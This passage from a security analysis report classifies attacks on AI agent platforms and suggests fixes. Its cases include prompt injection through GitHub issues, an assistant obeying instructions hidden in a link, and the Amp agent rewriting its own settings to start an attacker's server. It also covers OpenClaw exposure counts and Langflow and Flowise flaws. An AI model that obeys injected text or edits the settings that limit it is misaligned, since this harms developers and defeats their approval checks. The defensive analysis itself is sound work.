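Of the 496 cases that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 393 used `ai-inference`, an action that only sends a prompt and returns text. These cases involved no agent with tools, and the danger came from what the workflow did with the returned text.

Their published counts also allow a comparison between actions that can check who started the job and actions that cannot. The shares in this table are calculated from those counts.

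| Action | Built-in check on who starts it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| `codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| `claude-code-base-action` | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| `run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The comparison between the two Claude Code actions is the most informative, because they come from the same company and run the same agent. The one without a check had a rate about 35 times as high. The check probably explains a good part of the differences between actions, but it cannot explain all of them, because people may use the two Claude Code actions for different tasks and copies of GitHub's old template inflate the figure for `ai-inference`. Before looking at checks, Wang and colleagues had found 881 workflows with a dangerous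 path. The action's own check blocked the path in 335 of them, while maintainers had added an effective check in only 56.

Maintainers can turn off an action's built-in check on users. The action in the Codex labelling workflow had such a check, but a setting allowed every GitHub user through.

#### How vendors and maintainers responded

Other people had already publicly reported 153 of the 496 cases, but nobody had fixed them. Wang and colleagues selected 187 of the remaining 343 for disclosure, choosing projects that seemed to be in use. In 102 cases the project had no private channel for security reports, so the researchers first had to ask for one. They sent full reports on the other 85 and received 26 replies. By publication, maintainers had fixed 21 of those cases, accepted three and acknowledged two, including the one in OpenAI's repository.

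*Comment and Control* reports seven acknowledgements, seven fixes or mitigations, and bounties from GitHub, Google, Anthropic and Snowflake. The two n8n templates described above were still marked only as reported.

Many small projects have nobody who handles security reports, so the low number of replies does not show that the findings were wrong. With so few replies, a deployer who copied a vulnerable workflow may never hear about the vulnerability from the original author.

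#### Why approval by a maintainer is a weak safeguard

Many projects let an agent run only after a maintainer applies a label or posts a command. The other product that Eykholt and colleagues tested worked this way. When a repository owner tagged an issue, the assistant read it, found the bug and proposed a fix. Its developers argued that an owner who tagged an issue consented to everything the agent then did.

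GitHub displays issues as formatted text, so the testers hid instructions from the owner in a link with no visible text. The assistant received the raw text and followed the instructions. When an issue contradicted the code, the assistant also tended to believe the issue, so a false bug report could lead it to propose a harmful fix.

The testers then reached the assistant's own servers. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands have little-known options that start other programs. Once on the servers, the testers could read copies of other customers' repositories. An attacker could also have prepared in private, because anyone could install the assistant on their own repository and it gave detailed feedback on failed attempts.

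*Comment and Control* describes another problem, in which an attacker posts a harmless comment, waits for a maintainer to approve it and changes the text before the agent reads it. An approval should therefore apply to a fixed copy of the text, shown to the maintainer exactly as the model will receive it.

Limits in code are more effective than approval or warnings, but they can have gaps. Google's Gemini action marked the stranger's text as untrusted and allowed the agent only a few commands, mostly for reading files. JAW still obtained credentials, because the permitted commands could read them from another process on the same machine. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, JAW needed an average of 1.3 attempts to get past the model's defences and six to get past the limits in code. Removing the credentials from that machine would have prevented this theft.

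#### Do these attacks belong to the prompt class?

Wang and colleagues present these flaws as a new type, "agentic workflow injection", which neither prompt injection nor script injection fully covers. They argue that it differs from ordinary prompt injection because it targets an agent inside a software pipeline, not a chatbot, and from script injection because the attacker needs to influence a model's decision rather than write valid code.

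The name usefully describes the weakness but does not justify a separate input class. In both studies' threat models, the attacker cannot edit the workflow, so a prompt-to-agent attack is a prompt attack for the same reason the earlier issue comment is.

Prompt-to-script attacks are harder to classify because two components interpret text that the attacker influences. The model reads the issue, and a script later acts on the model's answer. In GitHub's starter workflow, the final step was conventional script injection that depended on a quotation mark. But the attacker still had to get the model to write the harmful answer. These attacks also belong to the prompt class because the model is the first component to interpret the attacker's text.

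The difference between the two paths matters more for the repair. On a prompt-to-script path, the maintainers can restrict the model's answer to a fixed list of labels, or pass it to the command as a value that the shell never executes. As with other prompt attacks, an engineer can test the repair without a model. In this case, the engineer replaces the model's answer with a hostile one and runs the remaining steps in a test copy.

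A prompt-to-agent path has no such intermediate answer to check, so the maintainers have to restrict who can start the agent and what it can access, as in the issue-comment case. Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the text from the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads the attacker's words as the result of a tool call, so it should not count as a fix on its own.

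A team that counts reports only by input class would find none of these 496 cases under "workflow", although the maintainers could close most of them by editing a workflow file. The weakness field should therefore state which path the attack took and name the workflow file, so that others can search for copies of that file.

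## Attacks through configuration

In a configuration attack, the attacker either supplies a setting, such as a permissions file in a code repository, or exploits an unsafe one that already exists, such as a control panel with no login. Exploiting an existing setting may leave no evidence except requests that look like the owner's own.

### Settings the attacker supplies

A settings file in a cloned repository can remove an approval step before the developer types anything to the agent. This attack doesn't involve the model, so a model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't protect against it.

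A tool-server entry can do harm more directly, because whoever writes it chooses what the platform runs. To use an MCP server on the user's own machine, the platform has to start it, so the entry contains a command with the name of a program and its arguments. Engineers disagree about whether this design is itself a flaw, which affects who is responsible for a fix.

An attack that uses a tool server belongs to either the module class or the configuration class, depending on who writes the configuration entry that starts the server. If the attacker publishes a malicious server and the deployer writes the entry, it is a module attack. If the attacker writes the entry, it is a configuration attack, even if the entry starts a legitimate program that was already on the machine. Deleting the package ends the module attack, but the configuration attack can recur until somebody finds out how the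 attacker was able to write the entry.

Tools added through a tool-server entry may also lack protections that cover other tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw. IronClaw runs tools in a restricted environment when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through an MCP server.

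When an attacker supplies a setting, the analyst should check whether the platform showed the victim the full command before running it, and whether it asked for approval again after the command changed. Approving a folder or a server's name gives little protection if somebody can alter the command later. A prompt injection can also lead an agent to rewrite its own settings, which the next section covers.

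### Why unsafe settings strain the scheme

When an attacker finds an open control panel and types a command, the input is the same as if the owner had typed it. The analyst therefore has to classify the attack by what the deployer or vendor did earlier.

An attack should be classed as a configuration attack only when an unsafe setting let the attacker in. Most prompt and module attacks work partly because some setting was too permissive, so counting every attack that involves an unsafe setting would put them in this class too. For example, if a hostile email arrives by the normal route and makes an agent with no sandbox delete files, the class is prompt, and the missing sandbox goes in the weakness field.

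A separate fifth class for found settings would be more logical but harder to use, because early in an investigation the analyst often can't tell whether an intruder altered a setting or the deployer chose it. With a single class and a note of "supplied" or "found", the analyst can correct the note later without reclassifying the attack. Analysts should still count the two separately in statistics, since a rise in found settings may only mean that more people have installed the platform.

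### Six settings to check

| Setting | Unsafe value | What it permits | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network exposure | The platform accepts connections from any network | Strangers can contact the agent or its control panel | Scan the public address from outside, and list the listening programs on the machine |
| Authentication | No login, or a password or token that is easy to guess | A stranger can give orders as the owner | Connect from another machine without credentials, and check how long the tokens are |
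| Permission mode | Automatic approval of a whole type of action | One hostile instruction can cause many actions that nobody reviews | Read the stored approvals, then try a harmless action that should need one |
| Sandbox | Off, or covering only some tools | Tools can read and change files elsewhere on the machine | Put a harmless file outside the permitted folder and try to read it with each tool |
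| Credential storage | Keys in plain text where the agent can read them | An intruder can go on to mail, code and other accounts | Search settings files, logs and repository history for keys |
| Allowed commands | Commands that can start programs or send data out | The agent can get around the list | Check what each command's options can do |

The settings file alone is poor evidence of network exposure. João Cruz's post for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes users who let OpenClaw accept only local connections and then put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them. OpenClaw treats the forwarded requests as local, which can let anyone use it without logging in. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* recommends a reverse proxy as a protection, but with authentication on the proxy itself. CrowdStrike's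 *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* says that port forwarding or a mistake in a cloud provider's firewall rules can also expose OpenClaw. Neither appears in OpenClaw's settings, so the scan from outside is essential and should cover more than the default port, 18789.

Attackers find open servers quickly. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy server on that port, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while the more sophisticated ones bypassed the model and sent commands directly to the gateway.

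A login gives little protection if the password is weak, and Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. Versions under the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, could run with no authentication. People were still installing those versions after the developers had removed that option.

OpenClaw's permission mode includes an "allow always" choice, which approves future actions of the same type. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that classifies agent platforms, attributes to Microsoft the finding that most users choose it for convenience. An analyst should check what each stored approval covers. In CVE-2026-29607, OpenClaw attached the approval to an outer command that runs another command inside it, so an attacker could replace the inner command without triggering a new approval request. That was a vulnerability for the developers to fix, but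 a user who chooses "allow always" for every shell command has misconfigured the agent even on a version without the bug.

The way credentials are stored seldom lets an attacker in, but it affects how much they can take. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw keeps keys and tokens in plain text. In February 2026, someone offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000, and VentureBeat describes the victim's OpenClaw assistant as the main selling point. The seller promised the executive's conversations with the assistant, the company's production database and the keys to a trading account. A leaked gateway token, however, does let an attacker in. SecurityScorecard warns that users accidentally publish these tokens when they upload settings files to GitHub. Deleting the file leaves the token in the repository's history, so the deployer has to replace the token.

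Lists of allowed commands fail when a command can do more than its name suggests, as `ping` did in the attack on Claude Code.

### How many OpenClaw instances were open to attack?

Li and colleagues cite three figures for OpenClaw as of late March 2026: more than 500,000 instances facing the internet, more than 30,000 with "material security risks" and more than 15,000 directly exploitable. However, the figures come from three organisations that counted different things, and the two smaller figures date from several weeks earlier.

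| Figure | Origin | Date | What the source counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | Etay Maor of Cato Networks, in an interview with VentureBeat | 24 March | Results of a live search on Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines |
| 30,000 | Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct instances that daily scans found on the default port |
| 15,000 | SecurityScorecard | February | Instances that appeared vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on them |

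The largest figure has the weakest support. Maor said "almost half a million", which *ASTELD* gives as "500,000+". He said that the same check had shown 230,000 a week earlier. VentureBeat's article gives neither his search query nor any method for removing duplicates. Other counts were far lower. Censys itself counted more than 21,000 on 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Cato Networks (2026) reported more than 45,000 on 25 February, using another search engine, Shodan. OpenClaw did spread rapidly in March, especially in China, so some of the increase is probably real, but nobody can say how much without the query.

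The 30,000 figure is more reliable, but it is Cruz's count of all the distinct instances that appeared over 13 days, including any that their owners had already shut down. He did not test them for security risks. VentureBeat's table added the description "with security risks", and Li and colleagues strengthened it to "material".

SecurityScorecard found 42,900 internet addresses with exposed control panels and judged that 15,200 instances (35.4%) appeared vulnerable. Dividing by Maor's half a million instead would give a misleading 3%. Li and colleagues cite a different post for the figure, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, which contains the percentage but not the 15,200.

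The label "directly exploitable" also overstates what the scan showed. SecurityScorecard identified instances by features such as page icons and does not describe trying to break into any. It lists three flaws with public attack code, all fixed on 29 January. One requires the victim to click a malicious link and works even on an agent that accepts only local connections. Another involves a malicious project path in the Mac app, and the third is an escape from the Docker sandbox. None of the descriptions suggests that a stranger could take over a server just by connecting to it. The figure therefore mainly measures missing updates rather than unsafe settings.

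SecurityScorecard's numbers also changed quickly. An earlier snapshot had 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, so an instance is not the same as a machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 63% of deployments in that snapshot were vulnerable and 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution. SiliconANGLE (2026) called the whole 63% exploitable. The snapshot linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, while the later version of the post links 53,300, more than the number of addresses it found. The increase looks more like a change of method than a wave of attacks.

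None of these sources gives the number of instances that would have accepted commands from a stranger without a valid login, although that figure would be the most informative one about configuration attacks.

### Four agents with mostly default settings

Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot (a deliberately small agent) and NemoClaw (NVIDIA's protective wrapper around OpenClaw), assuming the attacker could already reach the agent. They kept the recommended default settings wherever possible, because a typical user would. OpenClaw therefore ran without a sandbox. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default because it works only on Linux, but they switched it on, as the project's documentation recommends.

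They tried 16 attacks. Eleven used messages from someone with permission to talk to the agent, and five used a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Under this report's classification, these are prompt and module attacks, and the settings affect how far they get.

| Agent | Successful attacks, of 16 | Not applicable | Successful attacks on the sandbox, of 5 |
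| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Nanobot, with its sandbox on | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The five attacks on the sandbox tried to change the agent's program code, change its settings, read its system prompt, read its environment variables, and read a secret in the user's home folder. All five worked on OpenClaw and none worked on Nanobot. This is good evidence that OpenClaw's defaults left those resources open, but it doesn't show how much a sandbox would have helped. The researchers never ran OpenClaw with its sandbox on or Nanobot with its sandbox off, so the table compares four different products rather than the same product with and without a sandbox.

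The attacks' success on OpenClaw also depended on the model. All 16 worked in the main tests, which used Qwen3.5, an open model. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, only five worked, and none of the attacks on the sandbox did. The researchers had not adapted the attacks to the new model, as a persistent attacker would have. OpenClaw still had no sandbox in these tests, so a deployer who checks a sandbox by asking the agent to read a forbidden file may see a refusal and wrongly conclude that the sandbox works. Calling the tool directly, without the model, is a safer test.

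NemoClaw and IronClaw were only partly protected. NemoClaw builds its settings into a container image so that the agent can't change them. This stopped the attack on its settings, but the researchers still extracted its system prompt. IronClaw protected its program code and credentials but not its settings file.

On all four agents, an attacker could read another user's private data and send messages to people outside the conversation. Pirch and colleagues found no protection against either attack in any of the products. Reports of such attacks shouldn't be classified as misconfigurations, because the deployer had no safer setting to choose.

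### Flowise: settings that ran as code

The advisory for CVE-2025-59528 describes a flaw in version 3.0.5 of Flowise, a visual workflow builder. A node called CustomMCP lets a user connect a flow to an MCP server by entering the connection settings as text, which Flowise must convert into structured data. A JSON parser can do this without executing anything, but version 3.0.5 passed the text to a JavaScript function that treats its input as code. Any code in the settings ran on the server with Flowise's privileges, so it could start other programs and read files. The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6.

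This case falls between configuration and workflow because the vulnerable settings belong to a node, and nodes make up a flow. The weakness is code injection either way, but the five-step procedure classifies the attack by how the text arrived. If an attacker sends connection settings to the server, the settings are the object and the code that reads them is the first interpreter, so the class is configuration. If a user imports a complete flow that an attacker shared with hostile text in one node, the class is workflow because the platform takes in the flow as a unit. The advisory describes settings that a user enters, so "configuration, supplied" is the better label for the CVE.

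The Flowise flaw also differs from Langflow's. Langflow components are Python code, so the main question was who should be allowed to submit it. Flowise ran the contents of a data field as code, which was a defect no matter who filled in the field.

An engineer who tests the fix should confirm that Flowise now rejects code in this field, and should separately check who has permission to add tool servers. A valid entry can name a program to start, so a user might be able to run commands even when the field works as intended.

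### The test for an insecure default

When an attacker gets in through an unsafe setting, the analyst needs to determine whether the deployer made a mistake or the vendor shipped a bad default. The analyst can tell by checking whether a deployer who followed the vendor's instructions would be exposed.

- If the answer is no, the deployer misconfigured the platform.
- If it is yes and another available setting would have prevented the exposure, the vendor shipped an insecure default.
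- If it is yes and no setting would have prevented it, the product has a flaw. Flowise 3.0.5 is an example: a login could limit who reached the field, but not stop the field from running code.

"Instructions" should mean the steps for the kind of installation the deployer chose, including setup screens and error messages. A warning on a page that those steps never mention should not count. Langflow tells deployers to turn off automatic login before they put a server online. If its server installation guide leads them to that advice, leaving automatic login on is a misconfiguration. Otherwise, it is an insecure default. For Nanobot, the classification depends on the operating system, because a Linux user who follows the documentation gets a sandbox, but a Windows or Mac user has no sandbox to switch on.

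A general warning doesn't change the result of this test, because it doesn't identify which setting the deployer should change. OpenClaw's installer displays prominent warnings, and its creator has said that most non-technical people should not install it. Vendors can cite such warnings in their defense, but Pirch and colleagues argue that security should not depend on the user's expertise.

The test is hard to apply to OpenClaw's network exposure because the sources disagree about the default. SecurityScorecard writes that OpenClaw accepts connections from all networks "out of the box". Li and colleagues write that it accepts only local connections, on a port that varies. This is hard to reconcile with the thousands of instances that Cruz found on a single port. Cruz, who shows the installation step by step, says that the user chooses during setup. The sources may describe different versions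 or ways of installing it. An analyst can settle the question for a particular report by installing the reported version on a clean machine according to the vendor's guide and checking which connections it accepts.

Cruz also documents that when users who had chosen to open OpenClaw to the network visited the control panel over an unencrypted connection, an error message blocked them. The message recommended an encrypted connection or access from the machine itself, but it also named a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, for anyone who had to stay on the unencrypted connection. This setting turns off the check that recognises the owner's device and leaves only a password or token. A deployer who turned it on was following the vendor's instructions, so the missing device check counts against the vendor. The deployer is still responsible for opening the panel to the internet. The deployer and the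 vendor share the blame for a one-letter token, because the deployer chose it and OpenClaw accepted it.

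## Attacks that combine several kinds of input

Some attacks use more than one of the four input classes. For example, injected text can lead an agent to rewrite its own settings, which can then let a command run without approval. Analysts often receive such an attack as a single report with one severity score, even though it exploits several defects that different people have to fix.

### Splitting a chain into findings

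MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, distinguishes between chains and composites of weaknesses. According to its *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, an attacker must be able to reach the weaknesses in a chain one after another, while those in a composite must all be present at once. MITRE's *CWE-352* adds that removing any one part of a composite eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

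The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out how to count vulnerabilities. CNAs should consider whether each problem could be fixed independently, but should treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability. For example, a memory error that occurs only when an arithmetic error occurs does not count separately.

These two tests can conflict when two conditions do harm only together but an engineer could fix either one. The procedure below merges such conditions but lists each possible fix. Like the earlier tie-breaking rule, it is a proposal and not a standard.

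1. List the steps in order, starting a new one whenever a different component acts on something the attacker influenced.
2. For each step, assume the attacker got that far by some other route. If the step would still break a rule that the platform should enforce, it is a separate finding.
3. Merge conditions that are harmful only in combination, and list every fix that would work.
4. Give each finding its own input class, weakness and remediation owner. If a step only carries out what an earlier one allowed, it needs no class.
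5. Label the whole attack by the first object the attacker controlled, and record which fix breaks the chain.

### An agent that changed its own settings

Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp kept a list of commands it could run without approval in the VS Code settings file, which also listed its MCP servers. The file was in the user's private folder, where most coding agents could not have changed it because they can write only inside the project. But Amp could write outside the project without asking, as the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in July 2025 and described in Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*.

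Rehberger hid an instruction in a comment in a small program. When a developer asked Amp to explain the program, Amp followed the instruction and added an MCP server to its settings. Amp started the server immediately, which ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. The comment could also have told Amp to add commands to its list of approved commands.

| Step | Input class | Weakness | Who can remove it |
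| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model follows an instruction in a code comment | Prompt | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data | Nobody completely, though Sourcegraph can make it less likely |
| Amp edits its own settings file | Configuration, supplied | The agent can change the file that limits it | Sourcegraph |
| Amp starts the new server or runs a newly approved command | None of its own | For the server, no separate approval | Sourcegraph |

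The attack as a whole belongs to the prompt class but includes a configuration step. The single fix that stops it is to require the developer's approval before the agent changes its settings file. This blocks both routes, whereas requiring approval before a new server starts would block only one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends the same protection and compares the flaw to privilege escalation, in which an intruder changes a system's security settings to gain more access.

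Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days, but Rehberger does not explain how in his account. An engineer can test such a fix by attempting the edit through every tool that can write files, without using the model. An approved shell command might still change the settings even if the editing tool blocks the edit.

Amp's *How We Think About Permissions* argues that file edits need no restrictions because developers can easily undo them with Git. This is reasonable for program code, but undoing a change to the settings would not undo a command that had already run. Amp also has rules for blocking MCP servers, but according to its *MCP Permissions*, a server that matches no rule is allowed, so a deployer has to write rules that cover unknown servers. These rules are also settings, so they help only if the agent cannot edit them.

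The configuration finding would remain even without prompt injection, because the model could make the same change by mistake. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes the same two routes in Amazon's coding agent. Stopping an agent from changing its own settings may not be enough. Willison's *24th September 2025* (2025) reports Rehberger's finding that agents on one machine can change each other's settings. Operating system restrictions are therefore safer. For example, Anthropic lets administrators put Claude Code's settings in system directories, which a program running as an ordinary user normally can't change.

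Sometimes an attack depends on a setting the deployer chose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes an attack in which a ticket in the project tracker Jira led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from a developer's machine. It worked only if the developer had turned off approval requests. The attacker supplied no setting, so this is still a prompt attack, but the analyst should record the missing approvals as a separate finding that the developer can fix.

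### A web page that took over Langflow

A logged-in Langflow user who visited a malicious web page could lose control of their account and then of the server, according to *CVE-2025-34291* by Obsidian Security, which found the flaw. Exploiting CVE-2025-34291 does not involve a model.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading another site's responses. A server can relax this restriction through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). Langflow's default CORS setting accepted every site and allowed requests that carried the user's credentials.

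This setting seemed harmless on its own because Langflow had other protections. A rule on its main login cookie kept browsers from sending it with most requests started by other sites, and since version 1.5, most endpoints had also required a key or token that browsers do not attach automatically. However, Langflow also used a refresh cookie, valid for up to a week, to obtain new login tokens. The rule on this cookie let browsers send it with requests from any site, and the refresh endpoint checked nothing else.

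| Step | Input class | Weakness | Who can remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's page calls the refresh endpoint, and the browser attaches the cookie | Configuration, found | The cookie rule permits requests from other sites, and the endpoint has no further check | Langflow's developers |
| The page reads the new login token | Part of the same finding | The CORS setting accepts every site | Langflow's developers, or the deployer since version 1.6.0 |
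| The page sends Python code with the token, and the server runs it | Workflow | The code checker executes code without a sandbox | Langflow's developers |

The cookie rule and the CORS setting count as one finding because the attack needs the cookie for the server to issue a token and the CORS setting for the attacker's page to read it. The code checker is a separate finding because anyone else with a valid token could use it. Its endpoint is the one behind CVE-2025-3248, which the developers had fixed only by requiring a login.

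The best single fix is to replace the CORS default with a list of permitted sites, which works whether the user interface and the server are on the same site or different ones. Changing the cookie rule would also break the chain, but it could stop Langflow from working when they are on different sites. Neither change stops someone who gets a token another way from running code. The developers were also working on a sandbox for the code checker, which could contain the attacker's code but would leave the attacker in control of the victim's account.

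The best label for the whole attack is "configuration, found", with a workflow step. The attacker first controlled a web page, but the victim's browser interpreted that page, not Langflow. Langflow received a normal-looking request with the user's cookie, and its unsafe settings let the attacker in. Because the request came from the user's browser, the attack could reach servers inside a company's network that a scan from the internet would miss.

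Responsibility depends on the version. Before 1.6.0, Langflow gave deployers no setting to restrict the permitted sites, so under the test in the previous section this was a product flaw. Versions 1.6.0 to 1.6.9 had the setting, but it was still insecure by default. The CVE Program tells CNAs that they should generally treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, particularly when they permit direct exploitation.

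VulnCheck's *Langflow <= 1.6.9 CORS Misconfiguration to Token Hijack & RCE* gives the whole chain one CVE, one severity score and one weakness label, which is for failing to validate where a request came from. This label is too narrow even for the token theft, which relied on cross-site request forgery (getting a user's browser to send a request the user did not intend). GCVE's *CWE 352*, a copy of the catalogue entry for such attacks, lists poor origin validation as only one of several weaknesses they require. The label also doesn't cover code execution, so someone searching by label for code-injection flaws in Langflow would miss this one.

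### Vulnerabilities that need a model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "LLM-in-the-loop" for vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only when a model is involved. The Amp flaw would meet this definition when an attacker exploits it through a code comment, but the Langflow flaw would not. The paper describes three roles that a model can have between the attacker's input and the sink.

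- **It generates something that another component executes.** In Langroid, a framework for building agents, an attacker could lead the model to put a malicious expression into a data query, which a Python library then evaluated.
- **It chooses an action.** The model selects a tool or fills in its parameters, as in the Amp attack.
- **It produces output that other software displays or parses.** *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a text file that led DeepSeek's chatbot to output a script. The script ran in the victim's browser and stole the token that kept the victim logged in.

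To find such cases, Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers reviewed them. Only 41 of the vulnerabilities depended on an LLM. Another 75 were in software built around LLMs but could be exploited without one, such as a flaw that let ordinary requests write files to the wrong folder. The researchers judged the rest unrelated to LLMs. They left doubtful cases out of the 41, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

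They then tested whether AI agents could repair the 116 relevant vulnerabilities, using five repair tools with four models each, for a total of 20 configurations. Two of the tools handled only Python projects. Each configuration received a description of the flaw but not the solution. A repair counted as successful if the program still worked and the patch blocked every version of the attack the researchers had prepared. The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, so they measured whether the surrounding software was safe.

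On average, the 20 configurations repaired 25.8% of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the other 75. The best configuration, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. The shares in this table come from adding up the published results for all 20.

| What the model produces | What happens to it | Vulnerabilities | Successful repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code or an expression | The software executes it | 20 | 34% |
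| A database query | The database runs it | 7 | 12% |
| A tool choice or parameters | The platform performs the action | 7 | 10% |
| Text or page content | The interface displays it | 4 | 8% |
| Structured output | The software parses it or passes it on | 3 | 55% |

The differences between categories are uncertain because the smallest categories contain only three or four vulnerabilities. The overall gap may also have other causes, although it remained when Ma and colleagues controlled separately for the repair tool, programming language, severity or year. When they controlled for everything together, the odds of repairing an LLM-in-the-loop flaw rose from 0.58 to 0.78 times the odds for other flaws. They give no confidence interval for the 0.78 figure, so it is weak evidence that a difference remains.

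The most common failure was a patch that kept the program working but left some version of the attack possible. Other patches blocked the attack but broke legitimate uses. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, had a flaw that let a model-written query create files through a database command called ATTACH. A repair agent's patch blocked queries containing dangerous words, including harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The developers instead configured the database to block the action itself.

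In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, a repair agent cleaned up dangerous page content on one path, but some messages took another. The developers restored the check at the point of display, which every message had to pass. These two cases suggest that engineers should repair such a flaw at the sink, where the program uses the model's output, since a filter on the output itself would have to catch every form the attack could take.

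### Several labels on one advisory

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related terms. They excluded 35 on packages unrelated to LLMs and randomly sampled 100 of the rest. Two people labelled each advisory with one or more categories from OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM applications, and their agreement was good (kappa = 0.76).

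Of the 18 advisories labelled as prompt injection, 13 also had at least one of two other labels. Ten had "improper output handling", which means that software uses a model's output without checking it. Ten had "excessive agency", which means that the model has too much permission or autonomy, and seven had both. In one advisory, an attacker's text changed a tool's parameters, and the software passed them without checking them to an endpoint that executed commands.

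Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label. This is not a strong argument against giving each attack a single class, because OWASP's categories describe different aspects of an attack. Prompt injection is how the attacker got in, improper output handling is a missing check, and excessive agency is a problem with permissions. One malicious email could produce all three labels, but under the four-class scheme it would be a prompt attack with two further weaknesses. The study does not measure the share of attacks that combine several input classes, and the 37% figure should not be read as that share.

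Shifat and colleagues applied their most common label, "supply chain", to 44 advisories. Not all of these are module attacks, because the label also covers vulnerabilities in non-malicious packages and the infrastructure around them.

Giving each attack a single class loses information that some teams need. Ten of the 20 advisories on excessive agency had no prompt injection label, so a team trying to reduce its agents' permissions would miss half the relevant cases if it searched only for prompt attacks. Analysts should count findings when measuring weaknesses and whole attacks when measuring how attackers get in.

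GitHub's advisory format also has no field for whether an attack needs a model. Its advisories often list prompt injection under conventional weakness labels such as command injection. An analyst who imports them should add this field and, if an attack involves a model, record which of the three roles the model has.

### Errors to avoid

#### Calling everything a prompt attack

Almost every attack on an agent platform contains text, such as program code, settings or web requests, so the presence of text does not make something a prompt attack. An analyst can test whether an attack belongs to the prompt class by removing the model or replacing its output with something harmless. If the attack still works, it is not a prompt attack. If it fails, the attack depends on the model, but it could still belong to the module class, as a malicious tool description does.

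Shifat and colleagues include an advisory for spacy-llm, a package that adds LLMs to language-processing software. The package let an attacker run code through a prompt template. Shifat and colleagues describe this as a path through prompts and model-generated content, but a conventional program usually fills in a template before the model receives the prompt. If that program executes the attacker's code, the model has no part in the attack, and making the model more resistant to injection would not prevent it.

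A flaw that an ordinary patch could fix may stay open if it is mislabelled as a prompt attack. A team that believes prompt injection can't be fully fixed may accept the report as an unavoidable risk.

#### Closing the report when only one step is blocked

Obsidian Security found the Langflow chain by starting with the platform's past vulnerabilities. The code checker still executed whatever code it received but now required a login, so the researchers looked for a way to obtain one.

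The response to Obsidian's report shows a similar problem. On the day Obsidian reported the flaw, the developers proposed changing cookie security in the user interface, but this had no effect on the attack because the server sets the refresh cookie. When Obsidian published its findings in December, more than four months later, the default installation of the latest version was still vulnerable.

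An analyst should therefore record separately whether the chain is broken and whether each finding is closed. Engineers should test each step from its own starting point. For Langflow, they would give the tester a valid token and check whether the code checker can still harm the server. The report can close when each finding is fixed or its owner has accepted the remaining risk in writing. In the Amp case, protecting the settings file would break the chain and close the configuration finding. The prompt finding would remain "mitigated", however, because another comment could still lead the agent to misuse a different tool.

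## Scoring severity

A severity score lets a team compare flaws. Most vulnerability reports carry a CVSS score. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns and maintains CVSS. Version 4.0 appeared in November 2023, but many records still have only a version 3.1 score.

The base score, the best-known part of CVSS, describes a vulnerability in general. It is based on the worst harm that can reasonably be expected across the environments where the software runs. It leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and how a particular company has set up its systems.

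### The base metrics and the formula

An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and most values have a numerical weight.

| Metric | What it describes | Values and weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
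| Privileges required (PR) | The access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary, such as the wall of a sandbox | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness or access the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

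When the scope is unchanged, the calculation has three steps:

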